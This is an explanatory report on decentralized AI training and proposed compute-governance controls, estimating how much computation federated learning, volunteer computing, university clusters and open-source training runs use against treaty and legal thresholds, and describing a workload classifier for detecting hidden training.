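# Sparing federated learning, volunteer computing and open research from controls on decentralized AI training

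## What decentralized training is, and which other activities resemble it

Decentralized training means training one AI model on computers that many independent parties contribute over the internet. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are normally trained in data centres whose owner controls every chip. Since about 2024, a few start-ups have shown that these models can also be trained in a decentralized way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run by the company Pluralis Research in which 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days.

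Some researchers in AI governance want governments to be able to restrict the training of the most powerful models. They see decentralized training as a way around such restrictions and have proposed controls to prevent this. Several older activities look rather similar from the outside. Phones jointly improve a keyboard's predictions, hospitals jointly train a tumour detector, and volunteers lend their computers to protein research. The same controls could also cover university clusters and open-source AI projects, for other reasons. How closely an activity resembles decentralized training depends mostly on what the machines send one another and how often.

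### Why large-scale training normally needs one cluster

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, and computes a gradient: for each parameter, how much the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols,

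$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the list of parameters after $t$ steps, $g_t$ the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. A model update is the resulting change in the parameters.

One chip would take far too long to do this, so developers divide the work among many. In the most common scheme, data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. They all average their gradients before any takes the step, so the copies stay identical. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and it must be sent at every step. For a model of 8.6 billion parameters at 16-bit precision, the gradient is about 17 gigabytes, and the usual averaging procedure moves roughly twice that amount over each participant's connection. At 300 megabits a second, a good home connection, one exchange would take about a quarter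 of an hour, while a step in a data centre takes less than a second.

Models too large for one chip require still more communication, because developers must also split the model itself, and the chips then exchange intermediate results several times within each step. Failures also interrupt training. Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could restart from a saved copy and swap in new hardware because it controlled the whole cluster. Conventional training, as Avraham and colleagues put it, assumes a very fast network of known layout, identical chips, and a stable pool of machines under one operator, but a group of strangers on the internet has none of these.

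### One loop under three names

The solution is to exchange updates less often. Researchers came to this idea from different starting points and gave it different names, so their methods look less alike than they are.

Federated averaging is the oldest of the three methods that matter here. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted to improve phone software with photos and typed text that users would rather not upload. Their method runs in rounds:

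1. A server picks a random share of the participating phones and sends each one the current model.
2. Each phone trains that model on its own data, taking many small gradient steps without contacting any other machine.
3. Each phone sends its altered model back. The photos and messages stay on the phone.
4. The server averages the returned models, with more weight for phones that hold more examples, and the average becomes the current model for the next round.

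If phone $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples and returns the model $w^k_{t+1}$, the new shared model is $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$.

Averaging whole models can fail, as it did when McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks from different random starting points. When both networks started from the same point, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone, which is why every round begins with a fresh shared copy. Averaging whole models cut the number of communication rounds 10- to 100-fold compared with an exchange after every step. That mattered for phones, which upload slowly and usually take part only while charging on unmetered wi-fi.

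Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, studied the same procedure without the phones or the privacy. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the step formula above applied to randomly drawn examples.) $K$ workers draw on one common data set, each takes $H$ steps alone, and then they average their models. At $H = 1$ this is ordinary data-parallel training. If $H$ equals the total number of steps $T$, the workers average only once, at the end. Stich proved that $H$ can grow to the order of $\sqrt{T/K}$ while $K$ workers still learn about $K$ times as fast as one. The proof covers only strongly convex problems, which have a single lowest point. Training a neural network is not such a problem, so the result was encouraging for neural networks but did not prove that the method works for them.

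The step to language models came with DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, all at Google DeepMind, present it openly as a variant of federated averaging. Each of $k$ workers starts from the shared parameters $\theta^{(t-1)}$ and trains alone for some 500 steps, which brings it to $\theta_i^{(t)}$. The workers then average how far each has moved:

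$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right).$$

A second, "outer" optimizer updates the shared copy, treating $\Delta^{(t)}$ as a gradient. If it only subtracts $\Delta^{(t)}$, the new shared copy is the average of the workers' models, and DiLoCo becomes federated averaging with equal weights. Douillard and colleagues found that an outer optimizer with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, worked better.

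With eight workers and a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02. A conventional run with the same computation and training time, which exchanged gradients 500 times as often, reached 15.30. Averaging every 1,000 steps rather than every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by only 2.9%. These models were tiny by current standards, but the approach has since been used on larger ones. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave freely.

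In all three methods, the machines receive a common model, train separately for a while, combine their changes and start again. This makes a control hard to draft, because a rule aimed at "training in which separate machines compute updates that are periodically combined" would cover a phone keyboard, a hospital consortium and, since combining updates after every step ($H = 1$) is a special case, every large data centre. These activities differ in the circumstances in which the training takes place.

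| | Who holds the data | Machines | Coordination and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, cross-device | Each phone's user | Phones, while idle and charging | The company behind the app runs the server, and users must trust it |
| Federated learning, cross-silo | Each hospital or bank | The institutions' own computers | A consortium or a trusted third party, under agreed rules |
| Distributed training | The developer | Data-centre chips at several sites | One organisation controls everything |
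| Decentralized training | Usually nobody in particular: the text is public | Anything from consumer graphics cards to data-centre chips | Strangers, whose work the system may have to check |

The digit-recognition networks in the 2016 experiments were also thousands of times smaller than the Pluralis model, with 0.2 and 1.7 million parameters.

None of these differences is fixed. Douillard and colleagues deliberately gave their workers dissimilar data, as in federated learning, and the final model was about as good as with randomly shuffled data. *The governance of federated learning* (Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci, 2025) describes a form of federated learning with no central server, in which participants exchange updates directly. Some decentralized training also departs from the loop. In the Agora system, each contributor holds only one of seven slices of the model,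 and intermediate results cross the internet during every step. Machines with the same slice occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. A definition based only on federated averaging would fit Agora's training run poorly, although it is about as clear a case of decentralized training as exists.

### Distributed or decentralized

Policy writing often uses "distributed training" and "decentralized training" interchangeably. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) propose distinguishing them. In distributed training, a single organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, usually because no one site can supply enough electricity. In decentralized training, a community provides the computers, as with INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with outside contributors.

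Kryś and colleagues add that decentralized training has no central coordinating entity, but they also note that no training protocol had become fully decentralized when they wrote. Agora still has one program that admits each new machine, and *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) keeps a central synchroniser, though its learners run independently. Taken literally, the condition would exclude most existing systems, so independent ownership of the machines is a more reliable test.

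The distinction matters because a control on distributed training falls on a company with lawyers and a compliance department, while a control on decentralized training may fall on someone with a gaming computer.

### Volunteer computing

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, and BOINC, a software platform that hosts many scientific projects, also run on volunteers' computers, but their resemblance to decentralized training is mostly superficial. A project's server splits a large problem into separate tasks and sends one to each computer, which returns the result. Each computer can finish its task without results from the others, so a slow one delays little beyond its own task. The server may build later tasks from earlier results, and it may give the same task to two computers as a check, but there is no shared model to synchronise.

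Volunteer computing resembles decentralized training in its scale and in who owns the hardware. At its peak, Folding@home drew on some 280,000 graphics processors, according to Kryś and colleagues, who use it to illustrate how much computing power the public can pool. They also caution that its raw speed does not translate into training capacity, because the workloads are so different. A control based on the number of chips a project directs, or on their combined speed, would not account for that difference.

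Volunteer computing and decentralized training sometimes overlap. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which approved volunteers with consumer hardware took 22 days to finish a training run that would have taken a standard eight-chip server more than three months.

### University clusters and open-source projects

Unlike a volunteer network, a university cluster has one owner, sits in one building or a few, and has fast internal links. Physicists, biologists and computer scientists share it by submitting jobs to a queue. AI training is one kind of job among many, and it is ordinary centralized training. Controls on decentralized training have to set thresholds low enough to cover dispersed machines, and thresholds that low also cover university clusters. A university can also contribute computing power to decentralized training. The Agora system's designers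 name universities and independent researchers among the owners of the idle computing power they hope to use.

Open-source AI projects publish their code, their trained weights or both. Many train on a rented cluster and are open only in what they release, so their legal exposure comes from rules on training size and possible liability for software that others use. Some are decentralized runs, such as *Covenant-72B*, which released its model under a permissive licence. Agora's code is public and anyone may apply to join a run, but by design no participant ever holds the complete model. Anyone drafting an exemption for "open-source AI" would therefore have to specify which kind of openness qualifies.

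### The worry, and the strictest proposal

Compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs, rests on the assumption that frontier training happens in a few large, conspicuous places. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that low-communication training weakens that assumption, because a developer could spread its chips over many sites, each too small to require registration. Rahman's simulations suggest that such a developer could exceed the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, though training would cost more than at a single site. The estimates extrapolate a long way from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies. They also concern a single well-funded developer that conceals its own hardware. Kryś and colleagues would call this distributed training, and it involves no volunteers.

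Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, told the news site Transformer that fears about decentralized training were overstated (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*). Only about a dozen companies own enough chips for frontier training, even across several sites, and governments can watch that many. This argument is persuasive for the largest runs but weaker for a limit set well below the frontier, where many more owners have enough chips.

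The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic under present methods, and where Rahman also works. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It measures training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers:

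- The treaty bans training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and further training of an existing model above $10^{23}$.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspectors and wait for approval.
- Below $10^{22}$ FLOP there is no oversight.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, about 500,000 dollars' worth in 2025, must be registered, sit in a declared facility and accept monitoring.

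The cluster limit makes the training limits harder to evade. Sixteen H100s at their full rated speed need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years for $10^{24}$, so one unregistered cluster could hardly reach the banned range. Several clusters working together could reach it, and MIRI tightened the definition of a cluster after Rahman's study, as *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains. The treaty's technical body may grant exceptions for activities such as medical technology. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and they call their numbers guesses.

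### The controls, and how much of this is law

Ten controls recur in the debate. Most of them appear in the treaty draft or in Rahman's review of countermeasures.

| Control | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Workload monitoring | Inferring from signals such as power draw and memory use what kind of task a chip is running |
| Traffic monitoring | Searching the volume and routing of internet traffic for signs of training, since encryption hides the content |
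| Bandwidth caps | Limiting the speed of internet connections so that machines cannot exchange updates quickly |
| Chip registries | Recording who owns each AI chip, with a duty to report sales, transfers and disposal |
| Location verification | Timing a chip's replies to servers at known places, which puts an upper limit on its distance from them |
| Licensing of chips | Building chips that work only while they hold a time-limited licence, which an authority renews |
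| Cluster registration | Requiring owners of chip clusters above a set size to declare them |
| Liability | Holding participants, coordinators or software authors legally responsible for an unlawful run |
| Whistleblower programmes | Rewarding and protecting insiders who report one |
| Inspections | Visiting declared or suspected sites, sometimes at short notice |

Rahman advises against bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring, and favours registries with location verification, whistleblower programmes, cluster thresholds and inspections. Location verification and chip licensing are the furthest from being usable because current chips lack the mechanisms they require.

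Very little of this is in force. The compute rules that Rahman counted as enacted by spring 2026 mostly apply to model developers. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident reporting on developers who train with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, with penalties of up to a million dollars. Neither law requires cluster owners to register their clusters. The United States came closest to such a requirement with Executive Order 14110, which called for reports on very large clusters and training runs but ended in January 2025. Its cluster threshold was also thousands of times higher than the one in the MIRI draft. When Rahman wrote, the Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips but has no provision for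 unauthorised training.

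## How large the affected activities are, and which thresholds they cross

Rules on large training runs usually define them by total operations. The thresholds range from $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the treaty draft's reporting duty begins, to California's $10^{26}$. Before writing an exemption, a drafter should find out which harmless activities come near these thresholds. The number of participants is a poor guide, because millions of phones can take part in training a model that one data-centre chip could train in a week, while a single university server can pass the treaty's reporting threshold in little more than a month.

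### Two ways to count operations

For language models, researchers usually estimate the computation from the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes during training. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction. Computing the gradient costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six. A model with ten billion parameters and a trillion training tokens therefore takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

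The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation) and by the time. Eight H100s, the contents of one standard server, perform about

$$8 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.4 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{15}$$

operations a second at 40% utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run job. At that speed $10^{22}$ operations take 3.2 million seconds, or about 36 days.

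FLOP, the total number of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, the number of operations per second. A petaFLOPS is $10^{15}$ operations per second and an exaFLOPS is $10^{18}$. Limits on training runs are set in FLOP, while limits on clusters are set in FLOPS or number of chips.

### Phone keyboards

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, had more than a billion installs in 2018, according to *Applied Federated Learning* (2018). Only a fraction of those phones help to train any one model, because Google trains separate models by language and location. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the number of phones available for each model at between 0.8 and 16.6 million. The models had only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

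The most detailed recent figures are in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Japanese model that Google trained over 38 days. Each of its 3,000 rounds used 6,500 phones. Of the 35.5 million phones that Google's servers recorded as ready to take part, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished any. An English model took 8,616 rounds over 85 days.

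If the model has 6.4 million parameters at 32-bit precision, a phone downloads about 26 megabytes each round and uploads the same amount, before any compression. Although each phone sends very little, the uploads from 6,500 phones total about 170 gigabytes a round, or about 500 terabytes over 3,000 rounds.

The computation is easy to bound, even with generous assumptions:

1. The English run had 8,616 rounds of 6,500 phones, or 56 million contributions.
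2. Suppose each contribution involved 10,000 tokens, far more than most people type in a day. The total is then $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ tokens.
3. Take ten million parameters, the size of the largest model in Google's newest system. Training on the phones then costs $6 \times 10^7 \times 5.6 \times 10^{11} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP.
4. Google first trains its keyboard models on public web text, which Xu and colleagues describe as half of a collection called C4. If that half held two trillion tokens, this stage would add $1.2 \times 10^{20}$.

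The sum is about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 1/65 of the lowest threshold, $10^{22}$ FLOP. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do this much computation in under five days. Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty such models by 2023. At this generous estimate, twenty of them would use $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is still below the lowest threshold.

Apple built a comparable system, which led to models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard, according to Daly and colleagues. Google has also used federated learning for emoji suggestions and suggested replies, and *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) mentions using it to rank search results within a phone's settings. These are modest conveniences, but a great many people use them, and the alternative is usually to collect what they type.

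Google's latest system moves training from phones to servers. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once, and the servers train the model inside protected hardware that hides the data even from its operators. The Japanese model used 17.8 million uploads, collected over about six days. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model from the new system matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions, with a privacy budget (a limit on what the model can reveal about any one person) a third as large. Training used as few as 14 server machines. Google still calls this federated learning, although the data leave the phone in encrypted form and the run looks like a small job in a data centre. A size threshold spares both the old system and the new one.

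### Hospital federations

Two earlier studies showed that federated learning between hospitals could work at scale. In EXAM (Dayan, Roth et al., 2021), 20 institutions trained a model to predict from chest X-rays and clinical records how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. On a standard measure of accuracy, the shared model did 16% better on average than the models the sites had trained alone. In FeTS (Pati, Baid et al., 2022), 71 sites used scans from 6,314 patients to train a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Its outlines of the part a surgeon would target were 33% better than those of a model trained on public data. Glioblastoma is rare, so no single hospital could have collected scans from that many of its own patients.

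The formula $6ND$ fails for such models if $D$ is the number of images. An imaging network applies each of its weights at a great many positions in a scan, so a single image costs far more than a single token. It is better to start from the cost of one pass through the network. Suppose that a three-dimensional network needs $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations to outline the tumour in one patient's scans, and three times as many to train on them. If training goes through all 6,314 patients 500 times, the total is

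$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 6{,}314 \times 500 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

These are assumptions about a typical network of this kind, not measurements from FeTS, but even if the true total were a hundred times higher, it would be only a fifth of $10^{22}$. With 30 million parameters and one "token" per scan, $6ND$ would have given about $6 \times 10^{14}$, about 30,000 times too low. A rule that prescribes a formula therefore needs a different one for images. A 30-million-parameter model takes up 120 megabytes at 32-bit precision, so 71 sites would upload about 8.5 gigabytes per round.

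The newer federations are moving from experiment towards regular use. The Cancer AI Alliance, founded in 2024, links four American cancer centres. Fred Hutch (2026) reported that, after a year of building the platform, members were testing eight projects on de-identified clinical data in March 2026. Dana-Farber, another member, put the combined data at over a million patients and announced plans for dozens of models within a year. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* lists the alliance's resources as 40 million dollars and seven technology partners. One project investigates why only some patients respond well to immunotherapy, according to The ASCO Post's *AI as Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*. The alliance's medical value is still unproven, because it has so far announced projects and capacity rather than measured results like those of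 EXAM and FeTS.

The US government funds a similar effort. In 2025 the National Cancer Institute and three cancer centres tested the connections of their own network. The institute's *Federated Learning* (2026) explains that in 2026 it is paying four centres to adapt MedGemma, Google's open medical language model, to match patients to clinical trials. Each centre trains a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original weights stay fixed, and only the adapters travel between sites. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Projects at Johns Hopkins Utilize AI in Cancer Research* (2025) reports that one of the Cancer AI Alliance's projects at Johns Hopkins also fine-tunes a large language model on health records.

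Language models bring hospitals much closer to the thresholds. Suppose a federation fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on the records of a million patients, at 10,000 tokens each. One pass through the data would cost

$$6 \times 2.7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP},$$

and the seventh pass would cross $10^{22}$. Longer records would get there sooner. Adapters would reduce the cost by about a third, because the computer can skip the gradients of the fixed weights. A pilot with a few thousand patients would stay far below the limit.

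The rule must also specify whose computation counts. Training the original 27-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens would have taken $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. A rule that added this to the hospital's own computation would put a small adapter above the treaty's ban threshold. The treaty draft avoids this by setting a separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for further training of an existing model, and other drafts should also set a separate limit.

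### Folding@home, BOINC and World Community Grid

Folding@home reached its peak early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when volunteers joined in large numbers. Its speed passed 1.2 exaFLOPS in late March 2020 and 2.4 exaFLOPS by 12 April. Besides its graphics processors, the network had 4.8 million ordinary processors, but Kryś and colleagues calculate that the graphics processors supplied about 94% of the speed. In one day at the peak rate, the network could perform

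$$2.4 \times 10^{18} \times 86{,}400 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. If a rule counted all computing instead of training alone, Folding@home would have passed $10^{22}$ in 70 minutes, $10^{24}$ in 5 days and $10^{25}$ in 48 days. The treaty draft would then have banned it within a week, in the middle of a pandemic, although it was simulating proteins and training nothing.

These figures are less certain than they appear. Folding@home's totals reflect the capacity of machines that have recently returned work, and many of those machines are idle for part of the day. Folding@home (2010), a set of statistics from that year, counted a processor as active for 50 days after its last result and a graphics card for 10. It gives the network's speed as 2,728 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations a second) when counting the operations each chip performed, and as 4,030 when counting the operations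 an ordinary PC processor would need for the same work. People usually quote the 2020 peak using the second measure. If the ratio between the two was the same as in 2010, the network would have needed about seven days to reach $10^{24}$ operations by the first measure, instead of five.

Numerical precision matters even more, because protein simulations rely mainly on 32-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. An H100 is roughly fifteen times as fast at 16-bit matrix arithmetic as at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the same number of operations takes more chip time in a protein simulation than in AI training. If a threshold doesn't specify the precision, whoever enforces it has to decide how to account for this difference.

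The other volunteer projects are far smaller. In August 2026, BOINC had about 25,000 active participants with 131,000 computers, and their average speed across all projects was 15.2 petaFLOPS, or $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ operations a day. At that rate, the whole platform would take about eight days to pass $10^{22}$ operations and two years to reach $10^{24}$. Its average speed equals the rated speed of about 15 H100s, just under the treaty's limit for an unregistered cluster. However, the donated computers would be far above that limit if measured by what their chips could do at 16-bit precision instead of the average speed they deliver.

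Membership figures can also overstate current activity. World Community Grid's *Statistics by project* (2026) lists 820,000 members and 7.7 million devices, but these are totals since 2004. Current activity is easier to judge from the work done in a day. On 15 February 2026, volunteers returned 2.2 million results, which had taken 497 years of processor time, equivalent to about 181,000 tasks running nonstop for a day. Individual projects can be very small. GPUGRID (2026), which simulates proteins on Nvidia cards, had 1,754 active computers.

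These networks have produced a good deal of science for their size. Folding@home has contributed to 226 research papers since 2000. Its *Happy 2026! (belated)* (2026) reports that in 2025 the project's simulations revealed new ways of targeting KRas, a protein that drives many cancers, and explained how mutations disable BRCA1, a protein important in breast cancer. BOINC Synergy's *Active BOINC Projects* credits the projects it lists with about 725 publications, including 234 for Rosetta@home, which predicts protein structures, 152 for climateprediction.net and 77 for World Community Grid. Publication counts are a poor measure of importance, but they show that these are working research programmes. The projects also run on small budgets. An older estimate puts a typical one at a few servers, a part-time administrator and about 100,000 dollars a year, so even a light reporting duty would be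 a noticeable cost.

A rule that counted only training would spare all of this, with two exceptions. One is Axiom, which BOINC Synergy lists as launched in January 2026. It trains a neural network on volunteers' computers, so a drafter cannot assume that everything on BOINC is simulation.

The other exception concerns data. A team at Microsoft trained a generative model on Folding@home's simulations, and the model can imitate them with a fraction of the computation. The recitals of the EU's AI Act count the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute. The Act's $10^{25}$ threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it doesn't cover a protein model. If another rule counted compute the same way without that restriction, years of volunteers' simulations might count towards the training compute of a model trained on them. The rule could prevent this by counting only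 data generated to train the model.

### University clusters

A limit on training applies to each run separately, so whether a single research group reaches it depends on how many of a cluster's chips the group holds and for how long. The times needed at 40% utilisation are below.

| H100s in use | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 days | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
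| 64 | 5 days | 46 days | 15 months | 12 years |
| 300 | 1 day | 10 days | 97 days | 2.7 years |
| 600 | 12 hours | 5 days | 49 days | 16 months |

The last two rows correspond to real clusters. In 2024, Princeton announced one with 300 H100s, and the University of Texas at Austin announced one with 600. Both were unusually large for a university at the time. Newer chips are faster, so the times will shrink.

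Almost any group that has a server to itself can reach the $10^{22}$ FLOP limit. Eight H100s cost about 250,000 dollars at the price the treaty draft assumes, which is a large but not exceptional grant purchase. A doctoral student who trained a model of three billion parameters on 600 billion tokens would use $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and would need approval under the treaty. Models of this size are far too small to compete with commercial ones, and people train them to study how training works.

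At $10^{24}$, by contrast, the main obstacle is that other researchers need the same hardware. A group would have to occupy all of Princeton's 300 H100s for over three months. Few universities would allow that for one experiment, though a national research facility might. A limit of $10^{25}$ or more spares almost all university research, at least for now.

### Open-source training runs

Open-source projects are much harder to place on this scale, because developers can openly release models of any size. The decentralized runs are in the lower part of the range. INTELLECT-1, with ten billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and roughly 1.1 trillion tokens, took $4.8 \times 10^{23}$, about half the threshold for the treaty's ban. An 8.6-billion-parameter model, the size used in the Agora run, crosses $10^{22}$ after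 about 190 billion tokens, a small amount of text by current standards.

These projects send far more data than a phone keyboard does, but only at intervals. INTELLECT-1's machines synchronised once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues. A full set of changes to ten billion parameters takes 20 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, before compression. Not all participants in decentralized training are hobbyists. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups in the field had raised about 145 million dollars by 2025, which is a tiny fraction of the leading AI companies' budgets but more than three times the Cancer AI Alliance's funding.

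Centralized open projects are larger. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B on about six trillion tokens and published the data, code and weights so that other researchers could examine every stage. With 32 billion parameters, that comes to $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly above the ban threshold. Llama 3 405B, whose weights Meta released for download, is much larger still. Meta listed interruptions for 54 days of its training on 16,384 H100s, which amount to about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Meta is one of the largest companies in the world, so there is little reason to spare such a run as a vulnerable research activity. The case for sparing OLMo is much stronger, because scientists outside the large companies have few other ways to study how a capable model was made.

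### The activities against the thresholds

The table collects the estimates and shows whether each single training run is over or under each threshold. Continuing activities have no fixed total, so for these the table gives the time they would need to reach the threshold.

| Activity | Size | $10^{22}$ | $10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone keyboard model | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP | Under | Under | Under | Under | Under |
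| Federated tumour model | $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | Under | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| Hospitals fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter language model | $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per pass | Over from the seventh pass | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| BOINC, if all computing counts | 15.2 petaFLOPS | 8 days | 76 days | 2 years | 21 years | 208 years |
| Folding@home at its 2020 peak, if all computing counts | 2.4 exaFLOPS | 70 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days | 48 days | 16 months |
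| University server | 8 H100s | 36 days | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Large university cluster | 300 H100s | 1 day | 10 days | 97 days | 2.7 years | 27 years |
| INTELLECT-1 | $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Over | Under | Under | Under | Under |
| Covenant-72B | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Over | Over | Under | Under | Under |
| OLMo 2 32B | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Over | Over | Over | Under | Under |
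| Llama 3 405B | $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Over | Over | Over | Over | Under |

A threshold on total training compute, even one as low as $10^{22}$ operations, spares federated learning for phone keyboards and medical imaging without any exemption. It also spares Folding@home and almost all of BOINC if the rule counts only operations that train a model. Drafters can add that condition in one clause, and it protects volunteer computing more than any special status for charities or scientists could. The clause should also specify the numerical precision and whether earlier training of the same model counts.

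A threshold of $10^{25}$ or higher exempts nearly all of these activities without a special provision, because hardly anyone except large companies trains at that scale. Exemptions are harder to define between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, where the treaty draft would require approval. That range includes ordinary university experiments as well as the decentralized runs that the treaty is meant to control, and it may soon include some hospital projects. No single threshold separates these groups. Raising the reporting limit to $10^{23}$ would exempt most single-server research and the hospital example above, but it would also exempt INTELLECT-1, while lowering the limit to $10^{20}$ would cover the training of phone keyboard models.

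A compute threshold gives no protection against a control that does not depend on the number of operations. A bandwidth cap slows a volunteer's connection whatever the computer is doing, and a chip registry lists a graphics card whether its owner uses it to train models, simulate protein folding or play games.

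## Workload monitoring: false alarms and privacy

Workload monitoring also applies to a chip regardless of how few operations its owner plans to perform. It uses a program called a workload classifier, which has to distinguish AI training from running a finished model and from work unrelated to AI. The classifier could burden harmless activities in two ways. It may misclassify a protein simulation as AI training, an error that better classifiers can reduce. It may also correctly classify a hospital's work on a tumour model as AI training, and greater accuracy will not prevent this.

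### How a classifier recognises training

A training step runs the model to get predictions (the forward pass), computes the gradient (the backward pass) and changes the parameters (the optimizer update). Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it.

The update leaves the clearest trace, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). During this phase the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its power draw drops briefly. In a data centre, the chips also pause to exchange gradients, which makes the whole facility's power draw rise and fall about once a second.

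Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier on nine readings that Nvidia's cards already provide. These are processor use, memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the card's link to the rest of the computer. The classifier works as follows:

1. A program collects the nine readings once a second and cuts them into windows, usually of 30 seconds.
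2. It condenses each window into 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls.
3. A random forest evaluates these numbers. It consists of 400 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests that an algorithm derived from labelled examples, and together they produce a probability that the chip was training.
4. If the probability exceeds a chosen threshold, the program flags the window.

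The changes over time are essential because training and inference can put very similar loads on a chip. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 inference configurations on one data-centre card. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range typical of training.

### Measured error rates

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia card, from a laptop card to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised as something else, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 did not involve AI. They included 65 scientific computing runs, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies, along with cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

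| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows that the classifier got right | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows that it flagged | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows that it wrongly flagged | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows that really were training | 97.4% |

When the work was undisguised, the classifier made no errors on new runs if it had examples from all nine card models. With examples from only eight, it was at least 99.4% accurate on the one left out. With examples from only one consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50%, which is worse than chance. Rahman and Tajdari consider this weakness irrelevant in practice, since a regulator could collect examples from many cards.

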